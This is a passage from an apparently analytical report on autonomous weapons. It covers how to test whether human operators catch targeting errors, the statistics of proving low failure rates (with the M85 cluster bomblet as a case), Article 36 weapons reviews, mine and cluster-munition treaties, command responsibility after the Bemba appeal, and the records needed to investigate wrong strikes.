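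The **catch rate** is the proportion of planted errors that operators reject. Testers also have to measure how many correct targets operators reject, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. With 200 lorries on the road instead of 20, about 83 percent of the same software's matches are correct. If operators catch 80 percent of the false matches and reject 10 percent of the correct ones, about 96 percent of the matches they approve would be correct. If they catch only 20 percent of the false matches and approve everything else, the figure would be about 86 percent, which is too small an improvement to justify calling them a safeguard.

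As with the trial flights at the edge of the search area, a high catch rate takes a lot of testing to establish. Operators would have to reject 29 out of 29 planted errors before testers could be fairly confident that the true rate is above 90 percent. If one picture in 50 is a planted error, the test needs 1,450 pictures, which take about two and a half hours to view at six seconds each. A force could split the pictures among twenty operators, but it would then learn only the group's average and could miss one operator who approves everything.

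**Minimum review time.** Testers can vary how long operators see each picture to find the shortest time in which they still reach the required catch rate. Setting a longer minimum doesn't help by itself, since an operator can let the time pass and then approve the strike without checking the picture. When there is less time before impact than the tested minimum, as is often the case in missile defence, the force should not count the operator as a check on that strike and would have to rely on narrower target profiles and tighter limits on area instead.

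After 2003 the army added incidents like the shoot-downs to Patriot training and taught crews to query the system's classifications. Hawley still found the courses too short and too focused on rote drills, and wanted crews to practise on hard cases in which the automation fails. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, and recommends telling experienced users clearly when an upgrade departs from the design they know. Examiners could test a crew's understanding of the system by asking, during an exercise, what the weapon will do if nobody touches the controls, a question that the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" in 2003 would probably have got wrong.

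**Staffing.** Hawley also criticises the army for moving Patriot crews to other jobs before they become proficient. A force can set a minimum time in post and keep records of it. Testers could set the length of a shift by planting errors in its first and last half hours and shortening it until the catch rate no longer drops between the two.

### Operators who know that they are being tested

All these tests may overstate how well operators catch errors. People who know that examiners have hidden mistakes among the pictures will look for them, and nobody in a simulator is afraid. On the *Vincennes*, by contrast, one gun had jammed, the ship was heeling in a sharp turn at thirty knots, and the crew had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend.

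Testers can partly address this by hiding the test. Airport security services routinely use software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A force could likewise plant recorded false matches during ordinary watches. This is risky with live weapons because the system must prevent an operator who approves a planted target from launching anything at it, and a fault in that safeguard could cause an accident. It is much safer on exercises and with unarmed munitions. Commanders would also have to tell crews that such tests happen, or a crew might dismiss a real anomaly as a test.

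Tests can expose poor supervision even when crews know they are being tested. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 recurred in later operational tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when crews faced unscripted situations they had not trained for. Those crews presumably knew about the tests. Surprising crews seems to matter more than hiding the test from them, so examiners should keep changing the kinds of error they plant.

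No exercise can reproduce the fear of being killed, so a force should treat the share of planted errors that operators catch in a simulator as an upper estimate of the share they would catch in combat. Even if they miss only one in a hundred, the commander has to plan for a worse rate under fire and should choose the search area and target profile accordingly.

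## Predictability: what testing and weapons reviews can establish

A commander who limits a munition's search area to keep the risk low relies on a prediction of what the munition will do there. The law requires such predictions because attackers must weigh the harm they expect and cannot limit effects they did not foresee. This is why the ICRC compares using an unpredictable weapon to firing blind.

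### A reliable weapon can be unpredictable

Reliability is how consistently a weapon works as intended, and predictability is how well people know what it will do in the circumstances of use. A 2019 ICRC report illustrates the difference with a landmine that explodes whenever something above a certain weight presses on it. The mine is very reliable, and anyone can explain how it works, but the person who lays it doesn't know who will step on it or when.

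Old artillery ammunition can be unreliable but predictable. If one shell in ten fails to explode, gunners who know that figure can still predict fairly well what a hundred shells will do to a trench.

The ICRC also separates two senses of predictability. A weapon is predictable in the narrow sense if people know how it works, and in the broad sense if they know what will happen when they activate it. The landmine is predictable only in the narrow sense. So is an anti-radar munition such as the Harpy, because its user doesn't know which radar it will find or who will be nearby.

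By this reasoning, every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, so a treaty that banned such unpredictability would ban every autonomous weapon, which the ICRC does not want. Measuring how often users' forecasts come true would be more useful. Before each of 50 trial missions, the crew of the loitering munition could write down a range of outcomes that it is 90 percent sure will include the result, such as one or two strikes, all on the northern road. A crew that understands the weapon should be right about 45 times. Examiners would also have to score how narrow the forecasts are, because a crew could nearly always be right by predicting only that strikes would fall somewhere in the square.

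### What a run of successes proves

Testing reliability is simpler because testers only have to count failures. If a munition fails in a fraction *p* of its trials and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 percent, testers who see no failures can rule out *p* with 95 percent confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

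So 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1 percent. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, a study of an Israeli cluster munition, calculated the exact numbers of trials, including for tests with a few failures:

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 157 | 208 | 257 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
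| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |

To show that software mistakes fewer than one lorry in a thousand for a target, testers would therefore need to try it on at least 2,995 lorries. King and colleagues are too lenient in suggesting that testers who see a failure can carry on until they reach the number in a later column. If testers may keep extending the test until the fourth failure, a munition that fails exactly 1 percent of the time has about an 11 percent chance of passing, not 5 percent. A purchase contract should therefore fix the number of trials in advance.

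The trials also have to be independent. If the software always classifies the same lorry the same way, 300 passes over ten lorries count as only ten trials, which can rule out only failure rates above 26 percent.

### Why results from the range may not hold in war

The figures apply only to conditions like those of the trials. If testers fly 270 missions by day and 30 by night without a failure, they can claim a failure rate under 1 percent for that mixture, but the night flights alone rule out only rates above 9.5 percent. A commander who uses the munition only at night has to work with the 9.5 percent figure.

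Testers can't try every situation, and the ICRC's 2019 report points out that they can't even know what share of the possible outcomes they have seen. Simulations let them run many more cases, but whoever builds them must already know which situations are critical and how to recreate them faithfully. The difficulty grows as the surroundings become more complex, which is one reason engineers find it much easier to make an aircraft's autopilot predictable than a self-driving car.

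Designers can make a weapon deactivate itself when it encounters conditions it was not tested in. This works best for conditions that a sensor can measure, such as darkness or fog. It is much harder to make a munition detect that lorries in the country where it is used are shaped differently from those on the test range.

**Deception.** The calculation is valid only if mistakes occur by chance, but an enemy looks for them. If the software wrongly matches one lorry in a thousand because of the way it carries a load of pipes, an enemy who discovers this can park lorries with pipes all over the square. The ICRC's 2025 position paper lists hacking, false signals and other countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Testers can give a separate team the munition's manual and a few weeks to play the enemy, then record which tricks succeed.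 This identifies weaknesses to fix or avoid, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often a real enemy would find them.

**Learned recognition.** Choosing what to test is harder for software trained on pictures, because it does not understand context and, according to the ICRC's 2019 report, makes mistakes that a human never would. Testers who pick the cases that look difficult to them may test fog and camouflage but miss a change in the road surface that confuses the software. If the software also keeps learning after launch, the trials will have tested a version that no longer exists. Freezing the software before the trials prevents this, but testers may still miss the cases that confuse it.

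**Interacting weapons.** Twenty munitions that share data may all repeat one munition's mistake, which trials of a single munition would never reveal. Testers would have to test the whole group together, so each trial would take twenty flights and 299 trials would take 5,980. Designers could avoid much of this problem by preventing the munitions from exchanging data about targets, though the munitions would then sometimes waste warheads by attacking the same vehicle.

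### What reviewers examine under Article 36

Article 36 of the Protocol requires the state to decide whether the test results are good enough before forces receive the weapon. This duty begins when the state starts to study or develop the weapon. Buchan stresses that the review must cover every rule of international law that binds the state, not only the law of armed conflict.

The article does not prescribe who does the review. Some states have standing committees, but a single official or a commander with a legal adviser can also do it. Buchan doubts that commanders on the battlefield would have the technical knowledge to review a weapon that uses AI.

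Reviewers study the weapon's specification, test results, computer models and likely effects, along with medical and environmental assessments. For a weapon with learned software, they must also understand how engineers trained the software. Reviewers need not be engineers, but they must work closely with engineers. Even then, a neural network's developers cannot always explain its behavior.

Lawyers disagree about the standard the weapon must meet. Schmitt and Thurnher would approve a weapon that can strike discriminately in at least some of its intended circumstances, while the ICRC's position paper requires that users be able to comply with the law in *all* of its normal or expected circumstances of use. If the loitering munition works well in open desert but poorly on shared roads, and the force intends to use it in both places, it would meet the first standard but not the second.

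The gap narrows in practice because reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions. Article 36 requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". In the invented case, reviewers could allow the munition over desert and sea, by day, with one version of the software, and forbid its use on roads with civilian traffic. Buchan argues that reviews should work in this way and help commanders learn how to use complex weapons lawfully. An approval without conditions would do little to help the crew, whose main question is whether the square and its traffic resemble the conditions in the trials.

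### When a software change calls for a new review

According to the ICRC's position paper, states must review a weapon again if they modify it in a way that alters its function or effects. For an autonomous weapon, this includes any change, such as one caused by machine learning, that affects how it selects or engages targets. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper by the British organisation Article 36, would also require a review when a force connects existing parts in a new way, for example by reconfiguring a remotely piloted armed drone to take its firing instructions from a separate computer.

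Neither source explains how small a change must be to be exempt from review. A retrained classifier should be reviewed even if its average accuracy has improved. An update might halve false matches overall but cause the classifier to start misidentifying the most common type of lorry in the region.

Engineers could screen updates by running the old and new versions on every stored picture and sending reviewers any that they classify differently. That would be much cheaper than another 2,995 trials. But the stored pictures may not include a lorry that the new version misclassifies, so some new trials would still be needed.

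### How few states review their weapons

Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, although more than 170 are parties to the Protocol. The estimate is old, and some states may review weapons without announcing it. Even so, it weakens the argument that national reviews are enough to control autonomous weapons, because most states required to conduct them apparently do not.

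Two of the states known to review weapons, the United States and Israel, are not parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has said that Article 36 does not reflect customary law. Israel praises reviews but does not accept that customary law requires them. Buchan bases a duty for all states on an older rule, the obligation in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. This duty would require a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but not during development, and the review would not have to assess the weapon under other branches of international law.

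### Reviewing the crew and procedures as well

The 2003 Patriot accidents show how a review limited to the weapon can miss important dangers. Reviewers could have examined the interceptor's accuracy at length without asking what a battery in automatic mode would do if an officer ordered its launchers to "ready".

Article 36, the organisation, wants reviewers to examine the arrangement of people and machines. Its paper contains a list of questions for them, including these:

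- Which objects and people, other than the intended targets, might fit the target profile?
- Can a commander confine the weapon to an area and a period small enough to judge the consequences of its strikes?
- What does the weapon report back, and is that enough for a commander to decide whether it should continue?
- Can the commander deactivate it or change its settings after activation?
- Who answers for its technical performance?

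The paper concedes that these questions do not mark a clear line between enough control and too little, and that the answers affect one another. A weapon with a broad target profile, for example, may need a smaller area and a shorter operating time. The organisation therefore treats reviews as a way to carry out a new treaty obligation on human control, not as a replacement for one. Without such an obligation, a reviewer who finds that the commander learns almost nothing from the weapon may have no agreed rule for rejecting it.

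A review of this kind would also go out of date faster than a review of hardware, because the crews who took part will move to other jobs and their successors may have less training. A state could make its approval expire after two years unless new crews pass the same exercises.

### Treaties that regulate how mines and bomblets stop working

No treaty sets an error rate for selecting targets. Some older treaties regulate how a weapon must become harmless, which is a related problem because the user has also lost control of the weapon.

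The 1907 mine convention, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, requires unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour and torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed, but it specifies no tolerated failure rate or testing method for either. States that did not yet own suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and the rules bound the parties only in wars where every belligerent had joined the convention. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has not strictly applied in any war since, though it has influenced customary law on sea mines.

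The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, sets maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10 percent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If a force scattered 10,000 mines that only just met these limits, 1,000 would remain after 30 days and 10 would still work after 120 days.

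Hand-laid mines must meet the same limits unless the force fences, marks and monitors the minefield to keep civilians out. States could postpone compliance for existing mines by up to nine years.

The Protocol doesn't specify how many mines a state must test, or in what soil and weather. Showing the one-in-a-thousand rate directly would take at least 2,995 mines, each left for 120 days. A manufacturer might prefer to test the two mechanisms separately, which would take 29 trials to show that self-destruction fails in at most 10 percent of mines and 299 to show that the back-up fails in at most 1 percent. These rates can be multiplied to give one in a thousand only if the mechanisms fail independently, and a flaw or damage that disables one may disable the other.

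The Protocol sets no numerical limits for scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires, as far as feasible, an effective mechanism and a back-up that stops the mine working once it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons that nobody can stop follows this clause almost word for word, so it also lacks numerical limits, and a tester would not know how often the mechanism is allowed to fail.

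Most states soon decided that such limits did not protect civilians well enough from anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they agreed to ban the mines.

During the negotiations on the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), some states proposed exempting munitions with a failure rate below 1 percent. The final text sets no failure-rate threshold. Its main exemption limits the number of submunitions and requires each one to weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, be able to self-destruct, and have an electronic self-deactivating feature.

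Inspectors can check most of these features by opening the munition. It is harder to check whether the submunition detects the right object, and the treaty sets no standard for that. Submunitions that find their own targets with sensors are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. So the negotiators accepted autonomous target selection as one of several safeguards against indiscriminate effects, without asking how often it selects the wrong target.

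### The M85

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet that weighs about 300 grams. One common type of artillery shell scatters 49 of them, and each should explode when it hits the ground. Human Rights Watch reports at least two versions, the newer of which has a self-destruct device that should set off the bomblet if it fails to explode on impact. During the treaty negotiations, many regarded this newer version as the most reliable bomblet available, and its supporters claimed that fewer than 1 percent became duds, or unexploded bomblets. King and colleagues compared such claims with later tests and with what deminers found after two wars:

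| Source of the figure | Share of duds |
|---|---|
| Assumption of British commanders in Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Norwegian tests, 2006, weaker propellant charge | 0.92% |
| Norwegian tests, 2006, stronger propellant charge | 1.47% |
| Test of British stocks in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% |
| Deminer's recollection of sites in southern Iraq, 2003 | 4–8% |
| Three sites in southern Lebanon, 2006 | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

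The figures from Lebanon are the best evidence from combat. The researchers used the parts left on the ground to work out how many shells had landed. They excluded shells that had failed to open properly, which would have raised the failure rate if counted. At three other sites they could not calculate a rate but were sure it was well above 1 percent. At one of these, about 20 duds lay within an area 50 metres square. At a 1 percent failure rate, it would have taken about 40 shells to leave that many.

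The study could cover only places where someone had reported unexploded bomblets. It therefore missed sites without duds, and the average failure rate for all of Lebanon may have been lower than 10 percent. Even so, the claimed rate of less than 1 percent was a poor guide to what a particular village would face. The M85 failed less often than the older American bomblets used in the same war. Deminers thought that about a quarter of all the bomblets fired had failed, and most of those were the American types.

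In a 2006 test, the Norwegian army fired 9,408 bomblets and found 104 duds, or 1.11 percent. If each bomblet counts as an independent trial, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points, yet the dud rate at the Lebanese sites was roughly nine times the test rate. Firing another 9,408 bomblets at the same range would have narrowed the margin but would not have brought the estimate closer to the rate in Lebanon.

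The test did not show that the stock met Norway's 1 percent limit on failures. With the weaker charge, the failure rate was 0.92 percent, but bomblets with a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent would score 0.92 percent or lower in about 30 percent of such tests. The stronger charge makes the shell spin faster, which damages more fuzes.

The self-destruct device, the main reason for trusting the M85, was rarely needed in testing because nearly all the bomblets exploded on impact with the hard ground of the test range. The device had a chance to work in only 35 cases and failed in 9 of them, or 26 percent. If the same bomblets had fallen on soft ground and a fifth of those that armed properly had not exploded on impact, that failure rate would have left about 6 percent of all the bomblets as duds.

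The ground in Lebanon was mostly hard, so soft ground does not explain the duds there. Age may have contributed, since the bomblets were about 16 years old and the Norwegian ones 8 or 9. The firing charge may also have contributed, since Israeli guns can use a stronger one than the Norwegian guns in the test. In many of the duds that King and colleagues examined, damage during ejection or flight had stopped the bomblet from arming. A bomblet that has not armed can neither explode on impact nor self-destruct, so the back-up self-destruct mechanism often failed for the same reason as the main fuze.

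Norwegian People's Aid published the study in 2007 and re-released it in September 2025, after Lithuania left the convention. The organisation rejects claims that manufacturers have since solved the problem, and says that no cluster munition on sale or in development changes the study's main conclusions. It clears these weapons and campaigns against them. Its notice contains no new test data, but there are also no published combat results that show a rate of 1 percent.

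### What the M85 implies for acceptance tests

King and colleagues conclude that nobody could properly verify a treaty limit based on failure rates. Their conclusion is persuasive for a limit that relies on one average from one test range. A buyer can still learn a good deal from harder tests. Testers should use both old and new stock, ordinary crews, and the worst conditions in which the force expects to fight. They should report each condition separately, because an average can hide a poor result in one of them. British officials, for example, once combined the 2.3 percent result with a better one from factory acceptance tests to arrive at 1.9 percent.

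Testers also have to disable the main mechanism to test the back-up. For the M85, they could have disabled the impact fuze in several hundred bomblets. For the loitering munition, they would cut the radio link on every flight that tests the automatic abort. Otherwise, if the link works on 290 flights out of 300, they will have tested the automatic abort only ten times.

A low failure rate in testing can also make soldiers less careful. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's finding that the promise of a low failure rate "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85.

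Forces therefore need to keep measuring a weapon's performance after they accept it. This will be harder for an autonomous munition than for a bomblet. Deminers could count M85 duds because the duds were still lying on the ground, but a lorry that a munition wrongly destroyed may appear in the records as a successful strike. People outside the crew would have to examine pictures of what each munition hit.

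The force could then set a number of wrong strikes at which it suspends the weapon. If tests suggest one wrong match per thousand lorries, and the munitions examine 2,000 lorries in their first month of combat, the force should expect about two wrong strikes. If the tested rate held, five or more would occur only about 5 percent of the time, so at five the force would have good reason to ground the munitions until engineers find the cause. The drawback is that the force would discover the error only after civilians had been harmed.

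### What would settle how much predictability is enough

Trials can measure how often a munition errs, but they can't establish what error rate is lawful. The ICRC asks for reasonable certainty without giving a figure, and negotiators in Geneva have removed the word "predictable" from their draft.

Armed forces have used defensive guns and anti-radar munitions for decades. Comparing these weapons' error rates in combat and in tests could help show how well tests predict performance in war. If error rates were typically five times as high in combat, reviewers could require an error rate in tests no more than a fifth of the rate they would accept in combat. They can't use the ninefold gap between the M85's test and combat rates for this, because it comes from a mechanical fuze, not recognition software.

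Reviewers would still have to decide what error rate to accept in war. They could start with the error rate of the weapon the force would otherwise use, but few such rates exist for human crews in the same conditions. States could publish the test results that led their reviewers to reject a weapon or restrict its use. They would have to keep details of sensors and tactics secret, but a state could disclose that it had barred a munition from roads with civilian traffic because its tests could not rule out an error rate of one wrong match in 500 lorries. Other states could then debate whether that threshold was appropriate.

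## Commander responsibility: knowledge, records and the power to prevent

Suppose the loitering munition has passed its trials and its legal review, and on its eleventh mission it destroys a civilian lorry and kills the driver. The commander who ordered the mission may have breached the Article 57 duty to take precautions, depending on the commander's own choices, such as sending the munition to a busy road. Command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, is separate. It makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

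People often confuse the duty of precaution with command responsibility. A commander who skips the traffic survey may breach the duty of precaution even if nobody in the unit commits a crime. Even one who plans every mission carefully may be liable for a crew's crimes if he or she ignores reports that the crew is deliberately hitting buses. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, notes that a breach of the precautions duty is not itself an international crime, though the state may be held responsible for it. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* likewise explains that a commander can violate humanitarian law without committing a war crime.

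Commanders can also commit war crimes directly. Under Article 85 of the Protocol, a commander commits a grave breach by wilfully launching an indiscriminate attack, knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, if the attack kills or seriously injures people. A prosecutor would have to prove what the commander knew, but would not need to show that any subordinate did wrong.

### Control, knowledge and measures

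Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol tell states what to demand of their commanders. For trials at the International Criminal Court (ICC), Article 28 of the ICC's *Rome Statute* sets out when a superior is criminally liable. The basic elements are the same:

- *Effective control.* The superior must have been able in practice to prevent or punish the crimes, or to refer them to authorities who could. Judges look at whether the superior could issue orders, whether the troops obeyed, and whether the superior could discipline the troops or withdraw them from the fighting.
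- *Knowledge.* The Protocol covers superiors who knew of the crimes or already had information that should have alerted them. Article 28 covers military commanders who "should have known", which can include those who never set up a way to find out. Jenks and Roff (2022) read this as a duty to stay aware of what subordinates are doing. A civilian superior, such as a manager at a weapons manufacturer, must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.
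- *Measures.* The superior must have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them for prosecution.

According to the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act*, the doctrine is customary law in both international and internal conflicts, so it also applies to states that never joined the Protocol.

### The Bemba appeal

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo, an armed group that sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002. The ICC's trial judges convicted him as a commander in 2016 for murders, rapes and pillaging by those troops. The appeal judgment, ICC (2018), reversed the conviction by three votes to two. The majority found that many of the criminal acts fell outside the charges, which left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. It acquitted him of these because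 the trial judges had not properly established that he failed to take the necessary measures.

Bemba had set up inquiries and written to a United Nations representative, and a court martial had tried seven soldiers for pillaging minor items and small sums of money. The trial judges found the main inquiry badly flawed, partly because it did not pursue reports of rape. The appeals judges replied that flaws in an inquiry do not automatically count against the commander who ordered it. A court must establish that the flaws were serious and correctable, and that the commander knew of them and had the authority to correct them.

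The majority also held that commanders need not take every conceivable measure. They may weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks, and may choose the one that least disrupts operations if they can reasonably expect it to work. Judges must avoid hindsight and identify specifically what the commander should have done. Judges also need a rough idea of how many crimes the troops committed, because steps that would not stop 500 crimes might be enough to stop 20. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties Bemba faced in investigating from another country.

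Critics consider this too lenient. One contribution to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the words "all" and "necessary" call for a high standard and that the majority set quite a low one. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that distinctions based on distance could let commanders shirk their duties. Distance should matter less for a commander whose force has given them the power to withdraw every munition with one message. A force could therefore reduce its commanders' exposure to liability by giving them little authority, unless its own rules prevent this.

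### A weapon is not a subordinate

In the invented case, a munition chose the lorry. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) argues that commanders can be liable for an autonomous weapon much as they are for troops, because they can direct, restrict, replace or withdraw it. Spadaro answers that commanders do this with every weapon, yet nobody calls other weapons subordinates. Military training also assumes that soldiers have common sense and a basic morality. A commander could never punish a machine or send it for trial, so two of a superior's duties would be impossible to fulfil.

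Command responsibility also depends on an underlying crime, which normally requires a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias consider the physical act enough. They reason from cases in which a subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, but the superior can still be liable for failing to prevent the act. Spadaro finds the comparison weak because such excuses are exceptional among people, whereas no machine can form intent. Spadaro's reading fits Article 28 better, since the article refers to "crimes" that "forces" commit.

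Any liability for the lorry must therefore rest on a person's conduct. If the operator knowingly let the munition hit a civilian vehicle, the operator may have committed a crime, and the commander may be liable for not preventing or punishing it. The same applies if a planner or programmer committed a crime. But if the munition's behaviour surprised the operator, the operator probably committed no crime, in which case the commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent or punish one. The only remaining basis for liability would be the commander's own decision to launch.

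In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want courts to treat AI as a "digital subordinate". They focus mainly on decision-support software in Gaza. On their view, commanders would have to "train" the software by testing and correcting it, and only people would be punished. They value command responsibility because it can hold a commander liable who should have known. But applying it to software when no human has committed a crime would make negligent supervision of a machine an international crime. Legislators could decide to do that, but it is a large change for judges to make by analogy. Spadaro objects that it would punish people without sufficient guilt.

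One of their examples can be assessed without the new concept. In late 2023 Israeli forces used an AI tool to estimate the location of a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, from intercepted calls. They bombed the area despite internal warnings that the strike would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed more than 125 civilians. Because people had been warned of the likely destruction, a court could examine their proportionality judgement without asking whether the software was anyone's subordinate.

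### The accountability gap

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* describes an "accountability gap" in which existing law fails to attribute responsibility for violations involving autonomous weapons. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that commanders often lack the technical expertise to anticipate a weapon's behaviour, which makes it hard to say what they should have known.

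Overcash (2024) argues that a commander who launches a weapon without fully understanding whether it will act predictably and lawfully could breach international law. This answers much of the concern about commanders' technical expertise, because a commander can know that a munition is unsafe on busy roads without understanding neural networks. The software's complexity does not excuse a commander who never read the weapon's stated limits.

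A careless launch can be unlawful without being an international crime, because most war crimes under the Rome Statute require intent and knowledge, and the ICC's appeals judges have required virtual certainty about future events. National military law can punish carelessness more widely. Blycha and colleagues argue from civil cases that an AI system's unpredictability does not excuse the person who deploys it, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Their argument is a good basis for compensation, but criminal courts usually require more than foreseeability.

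Knowledge of a risk can also differ by rank. If each operator runs one mission with the 3 percent risk of a wrong strike calculated earlier, a commander who orders 100 such missions faces about a 95 percent risk of at least one wrong strike. The commander therefore knows of a danger that each operator could reasonably regard as remote, and has to plan for it. A court would probably not treat the 95 percent figure alone as proof of intent, since artillery commanders also know that some shells will go astray.

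Suppose engineers tested the software on every vehicle known to use the roads, the commander kept within every limit, and the munition then struck a new type of fire engine that had arrived the day before. Probably nobody committed a crime, and perhaps nobody breached a duty. Human soldiers also make honest mistakes that no court punishes. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) concedes that an accountability gap already exists in human warfare, but argues that states should not accept it as inevitable. It also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare this gap with the one for autonomous weapons, because those weapons work as parts of larger systems of people and machines.

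A commander's excuse of not knowing about a weapon's fault is much weaker after the first accident. Spadaro explains that the operator and the commander are then on notice, and the commander may have to suspend the weapon's use until engineers correct the fault. If the commander keeps deploying the faulty weapon and an operator, programmer or designer then commits a war crime with it, the commander could be liable for not preventing the crime.

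### State responsibility

A state can owe reparation even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces and, "if the case demands", liable to pay compensation. The crew launched the munition, so the launch counts as the state's act even though software selected the lorry. A claimant need not prove that anybody had a guilty mind.

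The claimant still has to prove a breach. Since target verification is a duty of conduct, a state that did everything feasible may owe nothing for the fire engine. Akkus (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, worries that uncertainty about whom to hold accountable will hurt victims' right to a remedy. States could avoid much of this by agreeing to compensate victims of wrong strikes regardless of fault. Such strict liability would be unfair in a criminal trial, but it is much easier to defend when the only consequence is a payment by the state.

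### From the elements to requirements

*Command Responsibility* (2021) derives three requirements from the doctrine. Commanders must be able to understand a weapon's capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces, to limit at least where and for how long it operates, and to investigate why it did something unexpected. A force could go further and write a requirement for each element, with its own figures:

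| Element | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The commander has the weapon's written limits, has trained on them, and hears within six hours of any wrong strike by the same software version | Question the commander about sample missions, and plant an incident report in another unit |
| Control | The mission order names who may launch, restrict and withdraw the munitions, with a deputy for each | Ask a crew at night who can withdraw them, then time the withdrawal |
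| Prevention | The force suspends the affected use within an hour of learning of an unexplained wrong strike | Order a suspension in an exercise, then try to launch |
| Punishment | Logs let investigators reconstruct what the munition sensed and what people saw | Stage incidents whose causes only the examiners know |

Incident alerts must reach other units, because every copy of the software may have the same fault. If one brigade's munition mistakes a crane lorry for a launcher, a commander in another brigade needs to know before the next mission. Alerts should also cover near misses, such as a dive that an operator stopped in time. Too many reports would make the important ones easy to miss, so the force has to filter them. Devitt suggests that a platform's logbook could condense uneventful hours and highlight events such as lost sensors or unexpected surroundings.

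The suspension test must include an actual attempt to launch, because the standby order that failed to prevent the second Patriot shoot-down in 2003 would have passed an inspection of documents alone.

A suspension need not ground every munition. Under the Bemba judgment, commanders may choose the least disruptive measure they can reasonably expect to work. If the fault concerns crane lorries, the commander could perhaps bar the munition from roads and keep using it at sea. If nobody can explain the strike, the commander has no good basis for such a partial measure and should suspend all use. This rule should apply alongside any limit on the total number of wrong strikes, because a single strike can reveal a serious fault long before the total looks unusual.

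### What the log must contain

Engineers have proposed flight recorders for civilian robots. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) calls for a standard device that continuously records sensor data and the robot's internal status, so that investigators can study accidents and near misses. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends tamper-evident logs of what a drone perceived, decided and did. It notes that regulations already require this kind of traceability for car software but not for drones.

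For the loitering munition, investigators would need at least:

- the original sensor pictures, with times and positions, as well as the labels the software gave them
- the software version, target profile and match threshold, and the scores of the vehicles it rejected
- the state of the radio link, and when each command left the control station and reached the munition
- what the operator's screen showed at each moment, and what the operator did
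- the mission order, the traffic estimate, and any earlier alerts sent to the commander, with the time the commander opened them

Records of rejected vehicles matter because they show whether the software nearly struck other lorries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that logs of AI agents include the plans an agent rejected. It also makes whoever runs a system that coordinates several agents responsible for keeping their records consistent. With twenty munitions, somebody has to keep the clocks synchronised, or investigators may be unable to tell whether an abort command came before or after a match.

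A technical log will miss some of the most important facts. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) gives a sample log of a drone flight and points out that a technical system cannot record non-technical events, such as why the pilot took off. Similarly, the munition's software would not record a commander's spoken remark that "anything on that road is hostile." To capture such a remark, the force would need voice recordings in the control room or notes written at the time.

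The munition also destroys its memory when it explodes. It can transmit its data before impact, but jamming may prevent that in the cases that most need investigation. A hardened recorder might survive, though it would add weight and might land in enemy territory. Another aircraft could collect the data over a short-range link. Recording also uses computing power. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that heavy logging can slow a vehicle down and that regulators must set logging standards before accidents happen. A force may have to record less detail during the search and full detail only in the seconds around each match.

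### Testing whether the log is good enough

Engineers can replay the recorded sensor data through the same software version and check that the software reaches the same decision. If it does not, the log is missing something that influenced the munition. Engineers can also alter a few log entries and see whether the system detects the change.

Examiners could test whether investigators can find out why people acted as they did, which replay does not show. They could stage 20 wrong strikes with inert munitions, each with a known cause, such as a false satellite position, an outdated target profile, a frozen screen or an operator who approved without looking. Investigators who had not watched the trials would then have to identify each cause from the records alone. If the pass mark were 18 out of 20, records that let investigators identify only 80 percent of causes would still pass about 21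 percent of the time, so the force might want more trials.

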